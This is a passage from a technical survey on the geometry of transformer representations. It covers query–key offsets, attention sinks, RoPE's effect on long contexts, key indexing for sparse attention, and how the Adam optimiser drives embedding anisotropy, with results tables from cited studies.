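|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Learned vectors added to the input | 0.84 | 11 |
| BERT | Learned vectors added to the input | 0.78 | 13 |
| BLOOM | Distance penalty on the attention scores | 0.30 | 10 |
| Llama 2 | Rotation of queries and keys (RoPE) | 0.14 | 9 |

The positional parts average to zero over a text, so they add nothing to its mean cosine. They make the spread more uneven by concentrating variance in about ten directions. In GPT-2, the positional parts change smoothly along these directions from one position to the next, so nearby tokens get similar scores. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the positional part alone gives a token's own position the highest score at more than 80% of positions. A theory that assumes evenly spread hidden states would miss this preference for nearby tokens.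 It would miss less in a RoPE model like Llama 2, whose hidden states carry much less positional information, although RoPE's rotation still makes the scores depend on distance.

### Token clouds within one text

Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, measured the clouds that attention actually works on. They took the first 1,024 tokens of 2,244 texts from the Pile, a large mixed corpus, and ran each text through Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. For each text and layer, they computed three quantities:

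- the mean cosine between its tokens
- the intrinsic dimension of its token cloud
- the neighbourhood overlap, meaning the share of a token's two nearest neighbours that are still its nearest neighbours one layer later

As a control, they cut each text into blocks and shuffled the blocks. The number of blocks ranged from four to 1,024, where each block was a single token. Shuffling keeps the same tokens and the same set of positions but destroys grammar and meaning, so any difference must come from how the model uses context.

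In Llama, the mean cosine between tokens in a text rose with depth and with the amount of shuffling. It stayed closer to zero for ordinary text, so coherent context keeps tokens from pointing in similar directions. The intrinsic dimension peaked in the early to middle layers, and shuffling made the peak higher. Neighbourhood overlap was lower for shuffled text around this peak and about the same elsewhere.

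Shuffled text can have both a larger offset and a higher dimension because the two indices measure different properties. Its token embeddings point more in a common direction, but the embeddings around each token are spread over more directions.

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) is a later version of the same paper that drops the cosine and overlap measurements and adds OPT 6.7B. It estimates the intrinsic dimension of a text's cloud of token vectors to be on the order of 10, in spaces of width 4,096. In 10 dimensions, a token's second-nearest neighbour is typically only about 10% further away than its nearest.

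If the dimension is 10, the formula of Bruno and colleagues implies that a context a thousand times longer would need an inverse temperature about four times as high to single out the nearest keys. The estimate of 10 is only a rough guide to the keys because it comes from raw hidden states, including their lengths.

The dimension also changes when tokens are pooled across texts. With only the last token from each text, it is typically around 40, and shuffling *lowers* it. Viswanathan and colleagues explain that last tokens from different texts share little meaning, so their point cloud reflects the variety of the corpus. The dimension measured within a text is the relevant one for theorems about how attention moves that text's tokens.

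Text encoders, the models that turn a whole text into one vector for search, can go much further towards a within-text cone. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, compared BERT with GTE, a BERT model fine-tuned for this purpose, on 1,000 Wikipedia texts. Their measure of concentration is the average squared distance of the tokens from the text's mean vector, divided by the squared length of that mean:

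$$s=\frac{\tfrac1n\sum_j|x_j-\bar x|^2}{|\bar x|^2}$$

If the token vectors have equal lengths, the within-text mean cosine is about $1/(1+s)$, so an $s$ of 0.1 corresponds to a mean cosine of 0.91. GTE had a lower $s$ than BERT, especially in the later layers. In the last layer its $s$ was close to zero, so all tokens of a text pointed almost the same way.

Hara and colleagues suggest that the training objective rewards this because it compares only the average vector of each text. Their bound on how far the attention step can spread the tokens stayed below 1 in every layer of BERT and GTE, so attention pulls tokens together both before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning mainly changes how much of the earlier spread remains when the model adds the attention output to the hidden state.

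The pattern does not hold for every model. Hara and colleagues scored pairs of texts by how much information is lost when their token embeddings are averaged. The score is high when two texts have similar means but differently shaped clouds of embeddings. Fine-tuning cut it from 0.396 in BERT to 0.018 in GTE, but raised it from 0.242 in MiniLM, a smaller model, to 0.313 in all-MiniLM-L12-v2.

### Does the geometry predict performance?

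Hara and colleagues tested 12 models and found that those with more concentrated token clouds tended to score better on a benchmark of 41 embedding tasks (rank correlation −0.62 between $s$ and the benchmark score). Their information-loss score correlated slightly more strongly with the benchmark score, at −0.68. An even spread within a text is therefore not a general sign of quality. These tasks use the average vector of a text, which makes concentration useful, but it may not be useful in the same way for predicting the next token.

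Viswanathan and colleagues correlated each text's intrinsic dimension with the model's average next-token loss on it. In all four models, texts with a higher dimension tended to have a higher loss, and this correlation appeared from the early layers onward. For OPT 6.7B, the rank correlation was 0.69 when the dimension was estimated from two neighbours per token and 0.73 with larger neighbourhoods.

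They explain the link between the dimension of the last hidden states and the average loss in three steps. First, the last hidden states map linearly to the vocabulary scores, so the two sets of points have nearly the same dimension, with a correlation of 0.98 in Llama. Second, a softmax over scores that fill more dimensions tends to give a more uncertain prediction. For example, if the next-token probabilities are spread at random over $D$ candidate tokens, the expected entropy is about $\log D-0.42$. Third, the average entropy of the predictions nearly equals the average loss.

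The middle step is the weakest. The correlation between dimension and entropy in Llama is 0.6, and the toy example equates dimension with the number of candidates. Viswanathan and colleagues also used trained probes to turn Llama's intermediate hidden states into predictions, and around layer 20 the entropy of these predictions correlated negatively with the dimension, at about −0.5. Finally, the texts come from 22 very different sources, so differences between them might produce a correlation without dimension or entropy causing the other. Repetitive text, for instance, might be both easy to predict and confined to few directions.

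The link between evenness and accuracy varies between models. Machina and Mercer followed Pythia-70M through training and found that its accuracy on 16 task measures correlated with the evenness of its output table, with coefficients from 0.75 to 0.99. For Pythia-410M and 6.9B, the correlations ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, depending on the task.

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small language models, with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embedding tables, on the Pile. They varied the amount of text, batch size, weight decay and learning rate. Their main index was the entropy form of effective rank, computed from the singular values of the output table and expressed as a share of its maximum.

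The best models often had a high effective rank, but it was a poor guide to how well any single model performed. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, effective rank ranged from about 40% to 80%. Training settings explained much of this variation. As batch size increased, effective rank rose steadily, but the loss first improved and then got worse. Stronger weight decay also raised effective rank, but the smallest models performed best with weak decay.

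Some earlier studies had blamed low effective rank for small Pythia models getting worse late in training. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter model to match Pythia's configuration, except that attention and the feed-forward network ran in sequence instead of in parallel. It did not deteriorate. A version trained on less text with small batches had a much lower effective rank and still did not deteriorate, so low effective rank is not enough to cause the problem.

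Kulkarni and colleagues also measured hidden states, which had a high effective rank and a low mean cosine and changed little with the training settings. These measures did not explain the differences in performance either. However, they used only the last token of each text at the final layer. This shows how texts differ from one another, but attention depends on how the tokens within each text are spread in earlier layers.

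## Measurements of queries and keys in running models

Hidden states reach the softmax only after $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have reshaped them, so the most direct evidence about attention comes from the queries and keys themselves. To see which of their features matter, split every query into the mean query $\bar q$ and a remainder $\tilde q_i$, and every key into the mean key $\bar k$ and a remainder $\tilde k_j$. Leaving out the constant $\sqrt{d_k}$, the score becomes

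$$q_i\cdot k_j=\bar q\cdot\bar k+\tilde q_i\cdot\bar k+\bar q\cdot\tilde k_j+\tilde q_i\cdot\tilde k_j$$

The first two terms do not depend on $j$, so they cancel in the softmax. The other two are $\bar q\cdot\tilde k_j$, which adds the same amount to token $j$'s score for every query, and $\tilde q_i\cdot\tilde k_j$, which is specific to the pair.

The shared preference requires keys that differ along the mean query, and a difference in length alone can provide this. Suppose that all keys point along one unit vector $u$ and that key $j$ has length $\ell_j$. The mean query then gives key $j$ the score $\ell_j\,(\bar q\cdot u)$, so the longest key scores highest if $\bar q\cdot u$ is positive and the shortest does if it is negative. The sign of the offset between queries and keys therefore determines which keys score highest when their lengths vary, but has no effect when all keys are alike.

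### How the two means drift during training

In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey and colleagues tracked the cosine between each attention head's mean query and mean key during training. They used one model from MultiBERT, a set of retrained BERT models with saved intermediate checkpoints, and computed the means at each checkpoint over all tokens in 128 samples of Wikipedia text.

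In almost every MultiBERT head, the mean query and mean key moved towards the same direction or opposite directions during training. The cosine between the two means mostly ended positive in the first layers and negative in the last. The timing varied by head, with the means aligning within the first few checkpoints in one example and beginning to separate only after 8% of training in another. Chance does not explain the pattern, because the heads are 64 dimensions wide, where two random directions have a cosine of about 0 ± 0.125. Models trained from other random seeds gave similar results.

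Over the same period, the dot product of the two means grew in magnitude and attention became sharper in all layers. Godey and colleagues suggest that the drift makes scores larger and so allows sharper attention. But the decomposition above shows that the dot product of the means cancels, so its growth alone cannot sharpen attention. The drift can sharpen attention only through $\bar q\cdot\tilde k_j$, which requires keys that differ along the mean query.

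Their experiment on an untrained BERT layer fits this reading. As the offset in the inputs grew, the whole histogram of scores moved away from zero, downwards for some random initialisations and upwards for others. That shift can't affect the attention weights. The attention became sharper because the scores also spread out.

### Separate groups in trained models

Wertheimer and colleagues measured the queries and keys of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Wikipedia text, with checks on Gemma-7B and OLMo-7B. They recorded each vector before and after RoPE within the same forward pass. Switching RoPE off instead would have changed the inputs to every later layer, so the comparison would have mixed the effect of rotation with the effect of breaking the model.

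Before rotation, the keys of a head formed one tight group and its queries another, with cosines close to 1 within each group. The cosine between keys and queries was slightly negative on average.

The singular values of the key and query matrices also show that the vectors are concentrated along one direction. They measure how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. In Llama-3-8B, the first direction held over 75% of the total on average, and between about half and nearly all of it in individual heads. The mean was not subtracted, so this figure combines offset and spread, but the high cosines within each group show that most of it is offset.

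In an attention head with this geometry, most keys have a negative dot product with the query. A key at right angles to the query scores zero, which is far above the rest, so a key can get a high weight without pointing the same way as the query. Because the softmax ignores a constant added to all scores, the weights are the same as in the textbook arrangement, where unrelated keys score zero and matching keys score high.

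*Inference-time sparse attention with asymmetric indexing* (Mazaré, Szilvasy and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in one head of a Llama 3 model (layer 17, head 28). The keys and queries lay on opposite sides of the origin, and their dot products were almost always negative. *CSAttention* (2026) plots the queries and keys of a head in layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and they also occupy different regions.

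The projection matrices may help produce the tight groups. *KVSlimmer* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) plots the singular values of $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The query and key matrices amplify a few input directions much more than the rest, while the value matrix amplifies them more evenly, so neighbouring tokens have similar queries and similar keys but quite different values.

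They write the cosine between the keys of neighbouring tokens as a sum over the input directions of the matrix, in which direction $i$ contributes in proportion to $\lambda_i\,p_{t,i}\,p_{t+1,i}$. Here $\lambda_i$ is the squared amplification and $p_{t,i}$ is the component of the hidden state at position $t$ along that direction. Strong amplification alone does not make keys similar, because if the hidden states were spread symmetrically around zero in the amplified directions, the products $p_{t,i}\,p_{t+1,i}$ would be negative as often as positive. The keys form one tight group because the hidden states are already offset from zero in those directions, and the matrix magnifies this offset.

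### Separation is not universal

*Attention Under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares three models of about the same size on long texts from three benchmarks. The table gives the cosine between the mean query and the mean key, with the standard deviation across texts and context lengths.

| Model | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
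| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.584 ± 0.148 | −0.725 ± 0.098 | −0.681 ± 0.076 | −0.688 ± 0.105 |
| Ministral 3 8B | −0.724 ± 0.047 | −0.628 ± 0.086 | −0.613 ± 0.078 | −0.658 ± 0.045 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.068 ± 0.037 | −0.146 ± 0.034 | 0.024 ± 0.044 | −0.143 ± 0.080 |

In Llama and Ministral, the mean query and mean key point in clearly opposed directions in every layer tested. In Qwen3 they are nearly perpendicular. Their largest cosine similarity in magnitude is −0.146, which is less than two standard deviations from zero for random directions in 128 dimensions.

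Unlike the other two models, Qwen3 uses QK-normalisation, which rescales every query and key within a head before the dot product. This could explain the difference, but the models also differ in training data and many other ways, and nobody has tested this by training two models that differ only in QK-normalisation.

Chen and colleagues also plotted the cosines between individual queries and keys, computed after RoPE. They compared the last 256 queries of an 8,192-token text with 7,935 earlier keys, using one head per layer and leaving out the first token. The cosines stayed within a limited range around zero, and no query came close to aligning with any key. Chen and colleagues base a theorem about memory use on this observation.

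Small individual cosines may seem to conflict with a cosine of −0.7 between the means, but the two are compatible. For vectors rescaled to length one, the average cosine over all query–key pairs is

$$\sqrt{c_q\,c_k}\;\cos(\bar q,\bar k)$$

where $c_q$ and $c_k$ are the mean cosines among the queries and among the keys. If RoPE has loosened both groups to a mean cosine of 0.5, then a cosine of −0.7 between the means gives an average of only −0.35 over pairs.

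Theories that model retrieval as a query matching a nearly identical key therefore make an unrealistic assumption about these models. This matters less than it seems, because the softmax output depends only on the differences between scores.

### The attention sink as a short key

The weights of an attention head always add up to one, so even when no token is relevant, the head still has to put its weight somewhere. In many models it goes to the first token, which usually carries little information. If queries and keys were spread evenly around the origin, it would be hard to explain how one key could attract queries pointing in every direction.

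Wertheimer and colleagues found that queries and keys form opposed groups, so most keys score below zero with most queries. The first token's key is short and scores near zero with every query, so the first token easily receives more attention than most other tokens.

The effect is large at realistic sizes. In a head of width 128 with queries and keys of length 18, which is within the range of 15 to 20 that Chen and colleagues describe as common, an ordinary key at a cosine of −0.35 to the query scores −10. If the first key points the same way but is a tenth as long, it scores −1. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the first key then contributes $e^{-1}\approx0.37$ to the softmax denominator, and the 999 ordinary keys together contribute about 0.045. The first token gets 89% of the weight.

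If one of the other keys lies at right angles to the query, it scores 0 and contributes 1 to the softmax sum. It then gets 71% of the weight, and the first token gets 26%. The sink loses weight only when another key scores well above the rest, and Wertheimer and colleagues' attention maps show heads that behave this way.

In the decomposition at the start, the sink comes from the term $\bar q\cdot\tilde k_j$. The first key differs from the others along the direction of the mean query, so this term raises its score for every query. In a theory with centred queries, the term would be zero and the sink would not appear.

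*ValueDiff* (Park, Choi and Lee, 2026) gives another account, based on earlier work, in which the sink's key is positively aligned with most queries. The two accounts differ on the sign of the sink's score but not on its effect on the weights, because the score only has to be well above the others. The key lengths measured in Llama-3-8B support the short-key account. That account cannot apply to a model with QK-normalisation, which gives all keys nearly the same length, so any sink there must rely on direction.

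Sinks are also much weaker in some newer models. Park and colleagues define the sink rate as the share of heads in which the first token gets an attention weight above 0.3. The rate was 0.86 to 0.90 in the Llama 3 models and close to zero in Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS-20B. Qwen3.5 uses gated attention, in which a learned gate can turn down a head's output, and GPT-OSS-20B adds a learned sink score to each head's softmax. Either feature lets a head contribute almost nothing without attending to the first token, which would explain the low sink rates, although Park and colleagues did not test this by removing either one.

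Park and colleagues' main experiment gives indirect evidence that key length means different things in different models. To save memory, a system can delete the keys and values of tokens it is unlikely to need. One method, KeyNorm, keeps the tokens with the shortest keys. They tested it on 8,192-token inputs from RULER, a benchmark of synthetic long-text tasks, with room for only 2,048 tokens. Every method they tested kept the first token and the 128 most recent ones.

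KeyNorm, which keeps tokens with short keys, preserved 92% of the full model's accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 41% in Qwen3-4B and 12% in Gemma3-4B, both of which use QK-normalisation. Short keys therefore mark useful tokens in Llama beyond the attention sink. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of QK-normalisation, because KeyNorm also preserved only 23% in Qwen2.5-7B, which doesn't use it and on which every method did badly.

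### What rotation does to the groups

RoPE rotates each key by an angle that depends on its position, so it spreads out an off-centre group of keys. Wertheimer and colleagues proved how far the group eventually spreads in the simplest case, where all keys point along the same unit vector $v$ and their lengths change smoothly with position.

Let $\alpha_r$ be the length of $v$ within the $r$-th pair of coordinates that RoPE rotates, so that the squares of all the $\alpha_r$ add up to 1. The proof then has three steps:

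1. Over a long text, the part of the key in pair $r$ travels around a circle of radius $\alpha_r$. Its squared length $\alpha_r^2$ ends up split equally between the two axes of that pair.
2. Because different pairs turn at different speeds, their movements become uncorrelated. No direction that combines several pairs collects more than the best single pair does.
3. Rotation doesn't change lengths, so the total squared length stays the same. The largest share in any one direction falls from 1 to $\max_r\alpha_r^2/2$.

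They express the result as the stable rank, which is the total squared length divided by the squared length along the strongest direction. It is 1 for keys that all point the same way, and about 1.3 if one direction holds 75% of the squared length. RoPE multiplies it by $2/\max_r\alpha_r^2$. If $v$ lies within a single pair, the factor is 2. If $v$ is spread evenly over all pairs, the factor equals the width of the head, and the keys fill the space like uniform vectors.

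The theorem describes the limit of an infinitely long text, and real heads only approximate this simplified case. The amount of spreading at a given length depends on the rotation speeds. With Llama 3's base of 500,000 and a head of width 128, 35 of the 64 pairs complete at least one full turn within the training length of 8,192 tokens, and 46 do at 65,536 tokens. The 11 extra pairs therefore reach rotation angles that did not occur in training. The slowest pair turns by only about 1° over the training length.

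Within the training length, RoPE spread out the key and query groups somewhat, but it also pushed them further apart, so the average key–query cosine became more negative. The cosine began to rise only beyond the training length, which is about 2,000 tokens for OLMo and 8,000 for Llama and Gemma. In one Llama head at 65,536 tokens, the keys and queries overlapped completely in a two-dimensional projection. Before rotation, the same vectors stayed in separate groups at every length.

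The sink's weight changed at the same point, staying stable up to 8,192 tokens and then falling sharply towards zero. Over the same range, the highest dot product between each query and its available keys rose steadily. The unrotated vectors from the same runs showed no such rise, which suggests that it was not just a chance effect of longer texts having more keys.

In the worked example, the loss could be severe. If rotation scattered the 999 ordinary keys completely, their cosines with the query would vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.088. The few keys that happened to align with the query would contribute most of the total, raising the average contribution per key from 0.00005 to about 23. The first token's weight would drop from 89% to less than 0.01%. The head would then mix in whichever tokens the rotation had aligned with the query, instead of attending mainly to a harmless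 token.

### Testing the explanation with RoPE-ID

If this explanation is right, a model should handle longer texts when its key and query groups stay apart at any length and the rotation reaches its final state within the training length, so that longer texts bring nothing new. Wertheimer and colleagues designed a variant, RoPE-ID, to meet both conditions. It rotates only half of the coordinates in each head, which keeps the groups apart in the other half. In the rotated half, even the slowest pair of coordinates completes two turns in 4,096 tokens, and the fastest completes one every 32 tokens.

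They trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, with a context of 4,096 tokens, and tested them on RULER at up to four times that length. Two of the baselines meet one condition each. "High frequency" rotates every coordinate quickly, so the groups reach their final state early but don't stay apart. "HalfRoPE" rotates half of the coordinates at the usual speeds, so the groups stay apart but keep drifting beyond the training length. YaRN, an established method, adjusts the rotation speeds of an ordinary RoPE model when the model runs on long texts.

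| Average RULER score by model and text length | RoPE | High frequency | HalfRoPE | YaRN | RoPE-ID | RoPE-ID with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 4k tokens | 39.7 | 16.0 | 43.1 | 40.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| 1B, 8k tokens | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.1 | 35.6 | 29.7 | 35.6 |
| 1B, 16k tokens | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 30.3 | 14.3 | 30.8 |
| 3B, 4k tokens | 46.2 | 28.0 | 51.3 | 43.9 | 44.9 | 44.9 |
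| 3B, 8k tokens | 0.1 | 14.3 | 0.4 | 45.1 | 37.5 | 43.4 |
| 3B, 16k tokens | 0.0 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 40.1 | 22.0 | 42.0 |

Accuracy collapsed with ordinary RoPE and HalfRoPE as soon as the text exceeded the training length. High-frequency RoPE declined more gradually, but from a low starting score. Only RoPE-ID and YaRN kept most of their accuracy. The HalfRoPE result shows that keeping the groups apart is not enough to preserve accuracy on longer text.

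Part of the gain, however, comes from temperature scaling, which raises the inverse temperature on long texts, by about 30% at 16,384 tokens, to offset the growing number of competing keys. Without it, the 1B model's score at that length was less than half as high. More competing keys are a problem for any head, whatever the shape of its key and query groups.

Further runs with the 1B model support the condition on rotation speed. When the slowest pair completed one turn in 4,096 tokens instead of two, the score at 16,384 tokens fell from 30.8 to 16.1. Rotating a quarter of the coordinates gave 36.4 at that length, better than rotating half, but rotating an eighth gave only 2.2. Wertheimer and colleagues suspect that a model with too few rotating coordinates learns to infer position from the slow drift of its vectors, which does not carry over to longer texts.

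On LongBench, a benchmark that includes question answering, summarisation and code, RoPE-ID beat YaRN with the 1B model and lost to it with the 3B model. All methods scored similarly on three common-sense tests, so the change does little harm on short texts. The experiments show that a design based on the geometry works about as well as YaRN without adjusting the rotation after training. No run changed the sink while keeping the rest of the attention pattern fixed, so the experiments do not isolate the sink's effect.

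### How many directions queries and keys use

*Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry* (Gupta, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026) measured how queries and keys spread around their means, which a group's offset does not capture. The measure was the participation ratio of the centred queries and keys, computed for a whole layer with its heads joined together. The paper trained 36 small models to predict Wikipedia text character by character. The models had 4, 6 or 8 layers, about 4 to 8 million parameters and heads 64 dimensions wide. Each depth was trained from three different starting points for $W_Q$ and $W_K$, with four random seeds for each.

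During training, queries came to vary in more directions and keys in fewer in most cases. Averaging over seeds gives 54 training curves, one for each layer of each combination. The participation ratio of the queries rose in 49 of them, that of the keys fell in 50, and the gap between the two grew in all 54.

Layers whose keys narrowed more also tended to develop sharper attention, apparently because the effective rank of the score matrix fell. In the 36 curves where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ did not start out identical, narrowing keys correlated with a lower effective rank (0.84), and a lower effective rank correlated with sharper attention (0.77).

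To test for a causal link, Gupta and colleagues intervened on $W_K$ or $W_Q$ while training the 8-layer model, using five seeds and 15 epochs per run. In one type of run, they repeatedly shrank all but the 32 strongest directions of $W_K$ and then rescaled the matrix. In another, they reset its singular values to their initial ones every 100 steps. In two others, they kept $W_K$ or $W_Q$ fixed at its initial value.

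| Intervention | Attention entropy (lower is sharper) | Standard deviation of the scores | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.19 | 4.43 | 1.2066 |
| Narrow the keys | 2.08 | 5.41 | 1.2270 |
| Restore the initial key spectrum | 2.29 | 3.59 | 1.2159 |
| Freeze $W_K$ | 2.60 | 3.21 | 1.2172 |
| Freeze $W_Q$ | 2.55 | 3.59 | 1.2196 |

In every seed, narrowing the keys sharpened attention and keeping them broad softened it. But freezing $W_Q$ softened attention almost as much as freezing $W_K$, so the effect isn't specific to the keys. The scores also varied more when the keys were narrower. Rescaling $W_K$ after shrinking its weaker directions strengthens the others, so the sharpening may come from larger scores rather than from the lost directions themselves. All four interventions slightly increased the loss.

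Most pretrained models did not show this trend. Gupta and colleagues measured saved checkpoints of GPT-2 small, three Pythia models and two SmolLM2 models. The gap between query and key dimension grew over training in only one of the six, Pythia-70M, and in 17 of 116 layers. In GPT-2 small, it rose sharply during the first few percent of training and then shrank as the keys spread out again. The small models may have shown only this early phase.

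The correlation between narrower keys, a lower-rank score matrix and sharper attention held up better, appearing in GPT-2 and all three Pythia models but in neither SmolLM2 model. These quantities need not change together, since an invertible change of coordinates can alter the participation ratio of the keys without changing any attention weight.

### Why indexes built on keys serve queries badly

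The difference between queries and keys causes a practical problem. On long texts, most keys get almost no weight, so a system could save time by looking up only the few keys that score highest for each query. Search engines do this with an index, a data structure that groups or links similar vectors so that a search can skip most of them. Standard indexes are designed for queries that resemble the stored vectors.

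*RetrievalAttention* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how far 5,000 queries lay from the keys in Llama-3-8B and Yi-9B, using prompts of 128,000 tokens. The measure was the Mahalanobis distance, which expresses distance in units of the keys' spread in each direction. The queries were more than ten times as far from the keys as other keys were.

An index that groups keys into clusters had to scan 30% to 50% of the keys to find at least 95 of each query's 100 best keys. When sampled keys replaced the queries, the same kind of search had to scan only 1% to 5%. A graph index, which moves from one key to another more similar to the query, got stuck before reaching the best keys.

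Mazaré and colleagues sorted the keys of their Llama 3 head into 1,024 clusters, then assigned each query to its nearest cluster. An even split would give each cluster about 0.1% of the queries, but some received up to 10%. Queries that share a large offset tend to fall in the same clusters, even if they otherwise differ.

RoPE adds a second mismatch. Mazaré and colleagues built clusters from one set of keys and checked how evenly new keys filled them. The imbalance was greatest when the new keys came from a narrow range of positions, and it shrank when they used unrotated keys. Their method therefore clusters unrotated keys but computes the final scores with RoPE.

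Both groups solved the main problem by using queries to build the index. Liu and colleagues find the exact best keys for each query in the prompt, then link keys that appear together in these lists. A later query needs to be compared with only 1% to 3% of the keys. Mazaré and colleagues keep ordinary key clusters but train a small classifier to predict which clusters hold most of a query's attention weight. In Llama 3.1 8B, on texts of 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, this cut the share of memory the search had to read by a factor of about 20 and the search time by 60%. Both methods always include the first token and the most recent ones, which tend to score high for every query.

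Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAttention*, give an exact reason for grouping keys from the queries' point of view. Let $M$ be the average of $qq^\top$ over a head's queries. The average squared difference between the scores of keys $i$ and $j$ is then

$$(k_i-k_j)^\top M\,(k_i-k_j)$$

up to a constant factor. Differences between keys count only in directions that the queries use, and a direct measurement of the keys' spread ignores this. Two keys can be far apart and still get the same weight from every query, or be close together and get very different weights.

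In Llama-3.1-8B, $M$ has one dominant direction. Queries produced during generation had a median absolute cosine of 0.82 with it, compared with about 0.06 for a random direction in 128 dimensions. About two thirds of a typical query's squared length therefore lies along a single axis, which agrees with the strong offset that Wertheimer and colleagues measured. Almost every query gives different weights to keys that differ along this axis.

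Yu and colleagues' method clusters the keys under $M$, reads 1% of the tokens exactly and replaces the rest with one average per cluster. On seven difficult RULER tasks with 32,000-token inputs, it scored 86.30, compared with 87.04 for full attention. Clustering on the keys alone scored 85.42, and grouping tokens by position in the text scored 84.37. Taking the queries into account added 0.88 points, so most of the accuracy in this test comes from the other parts of the method.

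## Training experiments on the causes of unevenness and the effects of removing it

Measurements on trained models show an offset, but not what caused it or what would change without it. To find out, researchers either calculate how training moves the vectors or train models that differ in one respect. Most of this work concerns the output table, whose gradient can be written on one line.

### Rare tokens and the likelihood loss

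At each training step, the model takes the dot product of its last hidden state $h$ with the output row $e_i$ of every vocabulary item, and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities $p_i$. The loss is $-\log p_t$, where $t$ is the token that actually comes next. Its gradient with respect to row $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i}=(p_i-\delta_{it})\,h$$

where $\delta_{it}$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Training moves each row against its gradient, so the correct token's row moves towards $h$ and every other row moves away from it.

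Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, used this gradient to explain the cone. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so training pushes its row away from nearly every hidden state in the corpus. Any two rare tokens receive nearly the same pushes, so their rows end up in the same region. Gao and colleagues call this representation degeneration. They observed it in a Transformer with tied tables, trained to translate English into German, where almost all pairs of rows had positive cosine similarity. By contrast, the vectors of word2vec and the output rows of an image classifier were spread around the origin.

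Their proof starts with a token that never occurs in the training text, with all other parameters held fixed. If some direction $v$ has a negative dot product with every last hidden state, the loss keeps falling as the token's row moves along $v$, so the row grows without limit. Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states does not contain the origin. A final LayerNorm makes this almost certain. Its output is $h_j=g_jz_j+b_j$, where $g$ is the gain, $b$ is the bias and the coordinates of $z$ add up to zero. Dividing each coordinate by its gain and adding them up gives

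$$\sum_j \frac{h_j}{g_j}=\sum_j z_j+\sum_j\frac{b_j}{g_j}=\sum_j\frac{b_j}{g_j}$$

which is the same number for every text and position. Unless it happens to be exactly zero, the vector with coordinates $1/g_j$, or its negative, can serve as $v$. Moving a row along this direction lowers the token's score equally in every context, so it works like a bias term for rarity. The argument needs LayerNorm's mean subtraction and bias, so it doesn't carry over to the RMSNorm of the Llama models.

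For a token that occurs in a small share $\varepsilon$ of sentences, Gao and colleagues bound the squared distance between the best position of its row and that of a token that never occurs. The bound shrinks to zero with $\varepsilon$. It requires the loss on sentences without the token to be strongly convex in the row, which a penalty on long rows would ensure.

### The Adam explanation

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, found a gap in this account. The pushes away from $h$ are numerous, but each is weighted by the token's predicted probability. Since the probabilities add up to one, the gradients over the whole vocabulary cancel:

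$$\sum_i (p_i-\delta_{it})\,h=(1-1)\,h=0$$

Under plain gradient descent, with or without momentum, the mean row of the output table never moves, so the table can't drift as a whole. Rare rows can still gather in one region if common rows move the other way. Yet Biś and colleagues reported that the whole table does drift in transformer language models.

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, breaks the cancellation. It divides each parameter's step by the square root of the second moment, a running average of that parameter's squared gradients. In three models of different sizes, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the second moment of an output row was roughly proportional to the token's frequency ($R^2$ of 0.85 on average). For the same gradient, the step is therefore roughly proportional to one over the square root of the frequency, so a token 10,000 times rarer than another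 gets steps about 100 times larger.

Suppose that plain gradient descent moves a common token's row one unit along $h$, and moves the rows of a group of tokens 10,000 times rarer a total of one unit along $-h$. The sum of the rows stays the same. If Adam also moves the common token's row one unit, it moves the rare tokens' rows a total of 100 units, so the sum moves 99 units along $-h$.

To test this, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained models with Coupled Adam, which gives every row of the embedding table the same second moment, averaged over the vocabulary. The other parameters used standard Adam. They trained GPT-2-style models in three sizes, three times each, and two larger models with RoPE, once each, all with tied embedding tables. The third column below gives the length of the mean row divided by the average row length. This ratio is near zero for a centred table.

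| Model and amount of text | Optimiser for the table | Relative offset | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M parameters, 20B tokens | Adam | 0.82 | 3.03 |
| | Coupled Adam | 0.03 | 2.97 |
| | Gradient descent with momentum | 0.02 | 3.00 |
| 760M parameters, 20B tokens | Adam | 0.73 | 2.68 |
| | Coupled Adam | 0.01 | 2.65 |
| 2.6B parameters, 52B tokens | Adam | 0.40 | 2.257 |
| | Coupled Adam | 0.06 | 2.273 |
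| 2.6B parameters, 210B tokens | Adam | 0.41 | 2.131 |
| | Coupled Adam | 0.14 | 2.129 |

If the rows had equal lengths, a relative offset of 0.82 would mean a mean cosine of about 0.67, and 0.03 would mean 0.001. Both ways of restoring the cancellation removed nearly all of the offset, which is strong evidence that Adam's second moment caused it in these models. Some drift remained in the largest model. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect weight tying, because a tied table also receives gradients from its use as the input table, and those need not add up to zero, but they did not test this.

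Coupled Adam had a small effect on the loss, which depended on the amount of training. It helped the small models when they were trained on enough text, but the 2.6B model did worse with it after 52 billion tokens and as well with it as without it after 210 billion. Coupled Adam also changes the learning speed of every rare token's embedding, so the gains can't be attributed to removing the offset alone.

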